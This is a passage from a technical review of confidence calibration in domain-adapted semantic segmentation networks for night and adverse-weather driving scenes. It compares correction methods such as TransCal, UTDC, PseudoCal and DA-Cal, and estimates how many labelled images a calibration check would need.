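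These methods had an advantage over ordinary domain adaptation because they used matching daytime views, which a developer might not have. More recent methods have raised accuracy further. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) and *Ultra* (2026) both report an mIoU of 52.8 on the harder Dark Zurich validation set. Both use HRDA, the high-resolution successor of DAFormer. The unadapted convolutional networks listed in *PEPR* score between 12.1 and 15.2 on the same set, but part of the gap comes from HRDA's newer architecture rather than from adaptation.

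### Why uncertainty-aware IoU does not measure calibration

On the Dark Zurich test images, abstaining on uncertain pixels raised each network's score by about 2 to 3 points (best UIoU compared with mIoU), whether or not the network had been adapted to night. Adaptation with MGCDA raised both scores by roughly the same amount, about 13 to 15 points.

Sakaridis and colleagues take the rise of UIoU above mIoU as a sign that the networks are generally less confident in unrecognisable regions. That is plausible, but UIoU can also rise when a network discards a wrong label in a recognisable region. The wrongly predicted class then has one fewer false positive, and the true class's score does not fall. A network could therefore improve its UIoU by giving its mistakes lower confidence, without distinguishing dark regions from clear ones.

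The score at the best threshold depends only on how the network ranks its pixels by confidence. Changing confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would leave the score the same, even though the network might become badly overconfident.

Averaging UIoU over all thresholds from 0 to 1, as the ACDC benchmark does, makes the score depend on the size of the confidence, but can reward overconfidence. If every pixel is recognisable, a network that labels 80% of them correctly with a confidence of 0.8 everywhere is perfectly calibrated. Its UIoU equals its mIoU at thresholds up to 0.8 and is zero above that, where it discards every pixel, so its average UIoU is only 80% of its mIoU. If it gave the same labels with a confidence of 1, its average UIoU would equal its mIoU, but its ECE would be 20%.

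MGCDA scored slightly higher than GCMA at low thresholds, but GCMA was clearly better at high ones because MGCDA was less confident in recognisable regions. UIoU penalises that lower confidence, even though it could have made MGCDA better calibrated. The result also shows that a more accurate adapted network is not always more confident.

On ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues compared three sources of confidence for networks trained with labels from night images: a constant 100%, the usual softmax confidence, and the annotators' own mask, which gives unrecognisable pixels a confidence of 0 and all others 1. The table shows average UIoU at night.

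| Network | Constant 100% | Softmax confidence | Annotators' mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 52.2 | 51.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepLabv2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 59.2 | 59.1 | 67.1 |

Softmax confidence was no better overall than claiming certainty everywhere. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor proxy for confidence, but averaging over thresholds would penalise even well-calibrated softmax confidence. In the last column, which is more informative, knowing which regions people could not recognise added 8 to 9 points at night, compared with about 4 in fog and 1.5 in rain or snow. Mistakes in unrecognisable regions are therefore a much larger part of the problem at night than in bad weather.

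### Calibration before and after adaptation on ACDC

*DA-Cal* reports the closest available calibration results. Li and colleagues adapted networks from Cityscapes to ACDC with the same four self-training methods they used for game images. The table gives class-balanced ECE.

| Method | Source-only | Adapted | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACS | 0.4431 | 0.3245 | 0.1842 | 46% |
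| DAFormer | 0.3265 | 0.2282 | 0.1255 | 49% |
| MIC | 0.2584 | 0.1886 | 0.0884 | 41% |
| DiDA | 0.2584 | 0.1761 | 0.0884 | 48% |

Adaptation lowered ECE by 7 to 12 points, at least as much as in most of the synthetic-to-real comparisons. NLL fell by 38% to 49% and the Brier score by 19% to 27%. These results suggest that adaptation improves calibration, at least for self-training and on ACDC as a whole.

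Error remained large even for DiDA, which had the lowest ECE of the adapted networks. Its ECE was 0.1761, nearly twice its 0.0907 on GTA5 to Cityscapes. The oracles trained with ACDC labels also had ECEs 1.5 to 2 times as high as those of the Cityscapes oracles, so target labels did not remove the difficulty. However, ACDC has only about half as many training images as Cityscapes, which may explain part of the gap.

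All these figures pool fog, night, rain and snow, as does the 40-fold rise in calibration error that de Jorge and colleagues found on ACDC. Night makes up only about a quarter of the images, so a pooled improvement could hide worse calibration at night. If the pooled ECE were a simple average of the four conditions, MIC's 7-point fall could come from an 11-point fall in each of fog, rain and snow and a 5-point rise at night.

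Other results suggest that performance in one kind of bad weather is a better guide to performance in another than to performance at night. In the BRAVO challenge, Vu and colleagues gave each submission a summary score for each condition, combining its accuracy with the quality of its confidence estimates. Scores in fog, rain and snow had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with one another, but only 0.72 to 0.80 with scores at night.

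Accuracy results for individual conditions are less clear. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted DeepLabv2 separately to each condition, using seven methods that predate those in *DA-Cal*. At night, three of the seven lowered mIoU below the source-only value of 30.1. ADVENT raised it only to 31.7, and if its confidence rose appreciably, as its loss encourages, calibration may well have worsened. FDA, which gives source images some of the target's visual style, did much better, reaching 37.1. That closed 46% of the gap to the oracle's 45.4, more than FDA closed in fog (32%) or snow (40%) but less than in rain (67%).

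The oracle's lower accuracy at night also limits how much adaptation could improve calibration by raising accuracy alone. DeepLabv2 reached 45.4 when trained with night labels, compared with 52.2 in fog and more than 56 in rain and snow. A network that was equally confident in all four conditions would probably be most overconfident at night.

### An experiment for night alone

How adaptation affects calibration at night is still an open question, because no published study seems to compare networks' ECE before and after adaptation on night images alone, in either Dark Zurich or ACDC. The BRAVO challenge comes closest because it scores ACDC's night images separately, but its published ECEs are averages over several subsets, and it does not test adaptation.

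The datasets and methods for such an experiment already exist. A researcher could train source-only, adapted and oracle versions of one network, with Cityscapes as the source and ACDC's night training images as the target. The researcher could then test all three on the 106 labelled night images in ACDC's validation set, and repeat the comparison on Dark Zurich.

The most important step would be to report ECE separately for regions that annotators could recognise and regions they could not. The invented figures below illustrate why, assuming that a quarter of the pixels are unrecognisable and that the network is overconfident in every bin.

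| Region | Confidence and accuracy before | Gap before | Confidence and accuracy after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | 80% and 65% | 15 points | 90% and 82% | 8 points |
| Unrecognisable | 65% and 35% | 30 points | 85% and 45% | 40 points |
| Whole image | 76% and 58% | 19 points | 89% and 73% | 16 points |

ECE over the whole image falls by about 3 points, but the network becomes more overconfident in regions where people cannot check its labels from the image. A planner would receive higher confidence scores for the darkest parts of the road, where a warning is most important.

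The sample of 106 images is small but large enough to detect a substantial change. If pixels in the same image have the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the sample provides about as much information on accuracy as 2,100 independent pixels. The margin of error at 80% accuracy would then be about 1.7 points. For Dark Zurich's 50 validation images, it would be about 2.5 points, and probably more because they all come from one lap. The benchmark organisers hold labels for another 500 ACDC night images, so they could make the test much more precise by accepting confidence maps and reporting ECE.

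A rise in ECE in the unrecognisable regions would be evidence that adaptation harms calibration, even if ECE over the whole image fell, while a fall in both kinds of region would be evidence that adaptation improves calibration. To test whether a separate correction is still necessary, the researcher could fit one temperature on Cityscapes and another on half of the labelled night images, then compare them on the other half. If the night temperature removed much more of the calibration error than the Cityscapes one, the adapted network would still need a correction that daytime labels could not provide.

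## Whether target images without labels can supply the correction

Unlabelled target images can be used to measure a network's confidence but not its accuracy. In the earlier example where the road logit exceeds the pavement logit by 3, the network's confidence is 95%. The temperature that calibrates it is 1.23 if 92% of the pixels are road and 3.54 if only 70% are, though the network's outputs could be the same in both cases. Every method that works without target labels must therefore assume something about where the network makes mistakes.

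If one of these assumptions holds for driving scenes, the calibration error left after adaptation matters less, because a developer can remove much of it before deployment.

### Weighting source images that resemble the target

Wang, Long and colleagues proposed a correction, TransCal, for the adapted image classifiers they had found overconfident. It fits a temperature on labelled source images, giving more weight to those that look like target images.

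Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probability densities of an image $x$ in the source and the target, and let $\ell(x,y)$ be the network's loss on an image with label $y$. The average loss on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,q(y \mid x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$, and replacing $q(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int \sum_y \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

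The last expression needs labels only for source images. An image that is three times as common in the target as in the source counts three times.

Each step of the derivation rests on an assumption. Dividing by $p(x)$ requires every kind of target image to also occur in the source. Replacing $q(y \mid x)$ requires the relation between image and label to be the same in both domains.

The two densities are unknown, so TransCal trains a simple classifier to distinguish the network's features for source images from its features for target images. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, an image's weight is its predicted probability of coming from the target divided by its predicted probability of coming from the source. An image with a 75% predicted probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 3.

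Game images are easy to tell from photographs, which makes the weights unstable. Suppose the classifier gives 99 game images a 1% probability of being real and one unusual image a 99% probability. The unusual image has a weight of 99 and the others about 0.01 each, so it provides 99% of the total weight and almost entirely determines the temperature. Wang, Long and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times that of the classifier's probabilities, where $M$ is the largest possible weight. This factor is 256 when $M$ is 3 and 100 million when $M$ is 99.

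TransCal shrinks large weights by raising all weights to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 reduces a weight of 99 to about 10. The method sets $\lambda$ and the temperature together to minimise the estimated calibration error. This could favour weights that make the network look well calibrated over weights that estimate its calibration error accurately.

Adaptation makes source and target features more alike, which improves the overlap but makes the other assumption, that the same features have the same label probabilities in both domains, less likely to hold. The correct labels of a whole photograph do not depend on its dataset, but no game image looks exactly like a photograph. The features of a single grey patch may well occur in both domains, but the patch could be road 92% of the time in the game and 70% of the time on real streets. All the weights would then be close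 to 1, and TransCal would choose a temperature of about 1.23 when the right one is 3.54.

Both assumptions are harder to satisfy at night. Few daytime photographs resemble a night scene as a whole. They do contain small black patches, but these might show the shadow under a car, whereas a similar patch at night could be sky or an unlit building.

On VisDA-2017, the simulated-to-real collection, TransCal cut ECE from 25.7% to 7.8% for a network adapted with MCD and from 30.5% to 16.1% for one adapted with MDD. A temperature fitted on unweighted source images lowered it only to 23.2% and 29.1%, respectively.

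Other researchers found TransCal less reliable. *PseudoCal* reports that on DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in several styles, TransCal lowered ECE from 24.3% to 5.9% for one adaptation method, BNM, but raised it from 8.2% to 23.5% for another, ATDOC. With ATDOC, TransCal seems to have lowered confidence too far. When photographs were the target, the ATDOC networks were wrong on 25.1% of images, so overconfidence could contribute at most 25.1 points to ECE. Their ECE after TransCal was 26.7%, so part of the error must have been underconfidence. Without target labels, a developer would not have known which outcome to expect.

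### Estimating accuracy on the target

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, argue that weighting methods overestimate accuracy because they measure it on source images, where the network does better. These methods use target images only to train the domain classifier. Their method, UTDC, measures confidence on target images and estimates the accuracy there.

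To estimate accuracy on the target images, UTDC creates 50 altered versions of the labelled source images, for example by blurring, cropping or flipping them. It measures how far each version's features are from those of the originals and how accurate the network is on it. A straight line fitted to these 50 points then predicts target accuracy from the distance between source and target. If accuracy is 90% on the source and the prediction for the target is 72%, UTDC multiplies the source accuracy of every confidence bin by 0.8, so a bin with 95% accuracy on the source gets an estimate of 76% on the target. UTDC then chooses the temperature that brings target confidence closest to these estimates.

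Penso and Goldberger tested the corrections on nine tasks from Office-Home. The three adaptation methods are versions of adversarial alignment. The figures are calibration errors in per cent, computed with bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

| Adaptation method | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | UTDC | Temperature fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
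| CDAN+E | 31.34 | 16.73 | 22.09 | 7.93 | 5.22 |
| DANN+E | 29.97 | 15.41 | 25.25 | 7.78 | 2.76 |
| DANN | 24.01 | 13.69 | 29.64 | 10.30 | 2.44 |

TransCal did worse than the source-fitted temperature for all three methods, and worse than no correction for DANN. UTDC came much closer to the temperature fitted with target labels. When Penso and Goldberger gave UTDC the true overall accuracy for DANN, its error fell from 10.30% to 5.53%, so almost half of the remaining error came from the accuracy estimate.

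The paper tests only image classification. On driving scenes, the accuracy estimate would have to extrapolate from blurred or cropped game images to photographs. Accuracy would also have to fall by the same proportion in every bin, which won't happen if the shift reduces accuracy most for the network's most confident predictions. Detecting either failure would require labeled target images.

### Mixing pairs of target images

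PseudoCal needs no source images at all. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, start from the observation that correct and wrong predictions pull the temperature in opposite directions. With $N_c$ correct predictions and $N_w$ wrong ones out of $N$, the loss that temperature scaling minimises is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(T) = \frac{N_c}{N}\,\bar{\ell}_c(T) + \frac{N_w}{N}\,\bar{\ell}_w(T)$$

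where $\bar{\ell}_c$ and $\bar{\ell}_w$ are the average losses on correct and wrong predictions. A low temperature reduces the first term and a high one the second. Another set of images with a similar mix of right and wrong predictions, at similar confidence, should therefore have a similar best temperature.

The network's own predictions on target images cannot serve as the true labels for fitting the temperature. Every prediction would count as correct, so the loss would keep falling as the temperature approached zero and the network's confidence approached 100%.

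PseudoCal creates wrong predictions by blending pairs of target images to which the network gives different labels:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

*PseudoCal* blends two target images, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.65$ on the first, and uses the network's predicted label for the first image as the truth. The prediction on the blend counts as correct if it matches that label and wrong otherwise. The developer then fits an ordinary temperature on the blends.

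The method assumes that mistakes lie close to the boundary between classes, where blending is also more likely to change an image's label. This correspondence between mistakes and label changes fails at extreme blends. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, blending changes almost no labels, so the network looks too accurate. When $\lambda$ is close to 0.5, it is unclear which image should determine the label.

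In image classification, *PseudoCal* reports large improvements even at a target accuracy of 30%. On VisDA-2017, the method cut the ECE of a network adapted with MCC from 17.4% to 1.2%, compared with 1.1% for a temperature fitted with target labels. But on one target in the small Office-31 collection, it raised the ECE of a network adapted with ATDOC from 4.6% to 6.6%.

Confident mistakes are the main danger. Suppose a network has learned from a game that every flat grey surface is road. Real pavement then lies far from the decision boundary, so it keeps the label "road" after blending and PseudoCal counts that label as correct. If the network mislabels 30% of the grey pixels but blending changes the label of only 10%, and the logit gap stays at 3, PseudoCal chooses a temperature of 1.37. This lowers confidence from 95% to 90%, while accuracy is 70%. The calibration error on the blended images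 would be near zero, so it would not reveal the remaining overconfidence.

Blending may also be less informative for street scenes. Road is usually at the bottom of the image and sky at the top, so two overlaid scenes often have the same class in the same place. Blending road with road does little to test whether the label is reliable.

Li and colleagues later applied PseudoCal pixel by pixel to adapted segmentation networks, as a comparison for their own method.

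### Learning the temperature during adaptation

DA-Cal, which Li and colleagues designed for driving scenes, trains a small temperature network alongside the segmentation network. The temperature network has three convolutional layers and does the same job as the calibration network in local temperature scaling, but it also learns from unlabelled target images.

Each training step begins with a trial. DA-Cal copies the segmentation network, whose weights are $\theta$, and divides the teacher's logits by the predicted temperatures to get soft labels for both source and target images. The copy takes one training step on these labels:

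$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{soft}}(\theta, \psi)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the weights of the temperature network, which affect the copy through the soft labels.

DA-Cal then tests the copy on a mixed image of the kind that DACS uses, with true labels on the game pixels and hard pseudo-labels on the street pixels. If a small change in the temperatures would have given the copy a lower loss on this image, the temperature network moves in that direction:

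$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi L_{\text{mix}}(\theta')$$

Finally, DA-Cal discards the copy and trains the original segmentation network on source labels, hard pseudo-labels and the newly softened labels. The mixed image in this step contains the half of the game image's classes that the test left out. With DAFormer on GTA5 to Cityscapes, using the same half in both steps raised the ECE from 0.0578 to 0.0638.

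A single type of pixel shows what the temperature network learns. Suppose the network gives grey pixels a road probability of $p$ and the softened label is $y$. The trial step changes the logit gap $z$ between road and pavement to $z' = z - \alpha(p - y)$, which gives a new probability $p'$. If a share $r$ of such pixels has the label road in the mixed image, the effect of the softened label on the test loss is

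$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{mix}}}{\partial y} = \alpha\,(p' - r)$$

The temperature network therefore softens the label when the copy's confidence is above $r$ and sharpens it when the confidence is below $r$. In the earlier example, 70% of the game pixels are road, while the teacher labels all the street pixels road. With equal numbers of game and street pixels, $r$ is 0.85. DA-Cal would lower a confidence of 0.95 only to 0.85, even though accuracy on the street is 70%.

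Only the true source labels restrain confidence. If no source pixel resembles part of the target, such as the black areas of a night image, $r$ is 1 there and the test always favours a lower temperature, which raises confidence. The temperature network might still assign those areas a high temperature because of what it has learned from other dark or blurred areas, but the test on those pixels would not favour it.

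The temperature network could also learn separate rules for game and street pixels, and the source labels would then not constrain its behaviour on the target. Li and colleagues tested for this by training a discriminator to recognise the domain from the temperature network's features. The discriminator's loss barely changed when they trained the temperature network to hide the domain. They conclude that the temperature network does not depend on strong domain cues, but the loss could also have stayed nearly the same because the extra training had little effect on the features.

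DA-Cal comes in two versions. One runs the temperature network in the car on each image. The other builds the temperature into the training loss, so that the segmentation network produces corrected confidence by itself. With DAFormer on GTA5 to Cityscapes, the first version had an ECE of 0.0578 and the second 0.0603. Training took 22.5 hours instead of 16.2, which is less than half the time a three-network ensemble takes.

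### Results on driving scenes

For MIC on GTA5 to Cityscapes, PseudoCal cut ECE from 0.1042 to 0.0595, and DA-Cal cut it to 0.0459. DA-Cal also raised mIoU from 75.5 to 76.3, whereas PseudoCal leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The table gives class-balanced ECE for all comparisons.

| Source and target | Method | No correction | PseudoCal | DA-Cal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DACS | 0.2289 | 0.1580 | 0.0965 | 0.0932 |
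| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DAFormer | 0.1255 | 0.0818 | 0.0578 | 0.0632 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | MIC | 0.1042 | 0.0595 | 0.0459 | 0.0592 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DiDA | 0.0907 | 0.0538 | 0.0408 | 0.0592 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DACS | 0.2730 | 0.2094 | 0.1530 | 0.0932 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DAFormer | 0.1868 | 0.1447 | 0.0950 | 0.0632 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | MIC | 0.1668 | 0.1229 | 0.0822 | 0.0592 |
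| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DiDA | 0.1548 | 0.1165 | 0.0766 | 0.0592 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DACS | 0.3245 | 0.2375 | 0.1874 | 0.1842 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DAFormer | 0.2282 | 0.1763 | 0.1216 | 0.1255 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | MIC | 0.1886 | 0.1463 | 0.1056 | 0.0884 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DiDA | 0.1761 | 0.1391 | 0.0986 | 0.0884 |

PseudoCal reduced ECE by 21% to 43%, and DA-Cal reduced it by 42% to 58%. PseudoCal beat a temperature fitted on source images in every comparison, so the unlabelled target images added useful information. The advantage was sometimes small. For MIC on ACDC, ECE was 0.1567 with the source-fitted temperature and 0.1463 with PseudoCal. On SYNTHIA, a three-network ensemble beat PseudoCal for every method except DAFormer, where the two were about equal.

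Predicting a temperature for each pixel explains only a small part of DA-Cal's lead. When Li and colleagues fitted a local version of PseudoCal to MIC on GTA5, ECE fell from 0.0595 to 0.0564, less than a quarter of the way to DA-Cal's 0.0459. DA-Cal is a different form of adaptation as well as a correction, because it also changes how the segmentation network trains. For DAFormer, adding soft labels to the hard ones lowered ECE even when the soft labels were uncorrected.

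For MIC on GTA5, PseudoCal lowered the Brier score from 0.3034 to 0.2826, while DA-Cal lowered it to 0.2116. DA-Cal's ECE was only 1.4 points below PseudoCal's, and mIoU rose by less than a point, so much of the extra fall in the Brier score probably comes from giving wrong pixels lower confidence than right ones. That would be at least as useful to a planner as the lower ECE.

#### Why some results beat the oracle

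DA-Cal had a lower ECE than the oracle in four comparisons, three of them on GTA5. The oracle trains with target labels but gets no confidence correction, so its ECE is not a lower bound, and a corrected network can be better calibrated even if it is less accurate. For MIC on GTA5, the oracle still had a slightly better NLL (0.5390 compared with 0.5443) and Brier score (0.2044 compared with 0.2116).

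A stricter reference would be the adapted network with a temperature fitted on separate labelled target images. The image classification studies use this reference, and their methods that use no target labels rarely beat it.

#### ACDC and a probable misprint

DA-Cal's relative gains were smallest on ACDC, at 42% to 47%. With DA-Cal, MIC's ECE on ACDC was 0.1056, about the same as its uncorrected ECE on GTA5 to Cityscapes. The ACDC results are pooled, so they don't show whether DA-Cal works at night.

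The NLL of 0.0913 that Li and colleagues report for MIC with DA-Cal on ACDC cannot be right, given their Brier score of 0.3934. If a network gives the true class a probability of $p$, the pixel's Brier score is at most $2(1-p)^2$, and its NLL, $-\ln p$, is at least $1-p$. The average Brier score therefore cannot exceed twice the average NLL, or 0.1826 here. The intended NLL was probably above 0.9. A value of 0.9913 differs by only one digit and would fall between the 1.0034 for DAFormer and the 0.9341 for DiDA. The misprint does not affect the ECE figures.

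#### Settings chosen with target labels

Li and colleagues chose the number of layers in the temperature network by comparing results on Cityscapes, which a developer without target labels could not do. The choice made little difference. With DAFormer on GTA5, ECE ranged from 0.0569 to 0.0672 across one to four layers and from 0.0578 to 0.0710 across four learning rates, always below PseudoCal's 0.0818. Removing the image from the temperature network's input had a larger effect, raising ECE to 0.0791.

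All the results in the table come from the team that designed DA-Cal. Another group would need to repeat them before a developer could rely on gains of this size.

### Generating the target images

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?*, used no target images. They trained an addition to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on Cityscapes images alone, so that the generated images follow a given label map. They then used the label maps of the Cityscapes validation images to generate the same scenes at night, in fog, rain or snow, or in India. Each label map also served as the ground truth for the image generated from it.

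They fitted temperatures on these images for 40 networks trained on Cityscapes without adaptation, with a separate temperature for each predicted class. On real images, ECE improved for the following shares of the networks:

| Real test images | Networks with lower ECE |
|---|---|
| IDD (India) | 72.5% |
| ACDC, fog | 92.5% |
| ACDC, rain | 100% |
| ACDC, snow | 95% |
| ACDC, night | 90% |

At night, 36 of the 40 networks improved. No other result in this group of studies tests a correction separately on real night images. However, the share of networks that improved does not show how large the improvements were, and a strongly overconfident network will improve with almost any temperature moderately above 1. Temperatures fitted on labelled real images from the target generally did better.

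A further experiment suggests that the exact condition mattered little. Loiseau and colleagues generated 64 images for each of 28 prompts, including cities, seasons and types of weather, and fitted one set of temperatures on all the images. This improved ECE for every network in all four ACDC conditions, and for 78.6% of networks on IDD. (78.6% is not a possible share of 40 networks, so this figure must cover a different number.) When they left out the rain prompts, ECE in rain still improved for every network. The temperatures may therefore reflect how overconfident a network becomes on unfamiliar scenes in general, more than the effects of rain or darkness in particular.

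#### Choosing a network for the night

Generated images were also useful for comparing networks before deployment. Across the 40 networks, mIoU on generated night scenes correlated with mIoU on real ones at 0.85. The correlation for mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images was less than half as high, so a good daytime score was a poor guide to performance at night. About 500 generated images were enough for stable results.

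The advantage over daytime scores was largest for the most severe shifts. In fog, generated images did no better than Cityscapes images, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. A larger version of the image generator raised the correlation to 0.89 in fog and from 0.71 to 0.93 in India, but barely changed it at night.

The correlations for single classes were weaker. At night they were 0.82 for buildings and 0.72 for people, but only 0.44 for sky and 0.32 for buses. A high correlation also shows only that the networks rank in a similar order on generated and real images. If every network scored 20 points higher on generated images than on real ones, the correlation would not fall, but a temperature fitted on the generated images would be too low.

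Errors in the generated images could bias the temperature in either direction. If the generator draws a wall where the label map has a fence, a correct prediction counts as an error and the temperature comes out too high. The temperature comes out too low if generated nights are better lit than real ones, because the network then makes fewer mistakes than it would on real nights. Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the labels stay valid when the weather changes, which is questionable for a pavement under snow. At night, a generated image may leave labelled objects in complete darkness. ACDC's annotators can mark such areas as unrecognisable, but the generated labels have no such category.

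### How many labelled images a check would need

Without labels, a developer can look for warning signs, such as a few images dominating TransCal's weights, or PseudoCal and generated images giving very different temperatures. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that the correction is right, because the same confident mistake can affect several of them. If a network labels pavement as road with high confidence, blending leaves the label unchanged and DA-Cal's pseudo-labels repeat the error.

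A small labelled sample can catch such failures. Mean confidence needs no labels, so the developer only has to estimate accuracy. If pixels in the same image have a correlation of $\rho$ and every pixel has a label, the number of images needed for a 95% margin of error of $m$ at an accuracy of $a$ is roughly

$$N = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)\,\rho}{m^2}$$

The table uses an accuracy of 80% and the same assumed correlation as before, 0.05. The last two columns use labelling times per image of 90 minutes for Cityscapes and 3.3 hours for ACDC.

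| Margin of error | Images | Hours, daytime | Hours, night or bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 13 | 20 | 43 |
| 3 points | 35 | 53 | 116 |
| 2 points | 77 | 116 | 254 |
| 1 point | 308 | 462 | 1,016 |

About a dozen images would be enough to detect that a correction leaves mean confidence 10 points above accuracy, but confirming that the gap is below 2 points takes at least 77. The images must be a random sample of what the car will encounter. A separate check for riders or buses would need many more, since most images contain few or none. The overall gap could also be small only because overconfidence at night and underconfidence by day cancel out.

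The correlation also makes it wasteful to label every pixel when estimating accuracy. At a correlation of 0.05, labels for 100 random pixels per image give 84% as much information about accuracy as labels for all two million. An annotator could reach the 2-point margin by labeling 100 pixels in each of 92 images, which would take about 26 hours at ten seconds per pixel.

A developer with that many labels could also fit the temperature directly. With 100 labelled images, the developer could use 50 for the fit, twice the 25 that Kirscher and colleagues needed for a fairly stable one, and the other 50 to test the result. Methods that need no labels are most useful when a car has to work in too many cities and kinds of weather for anyone to label a sample from each.
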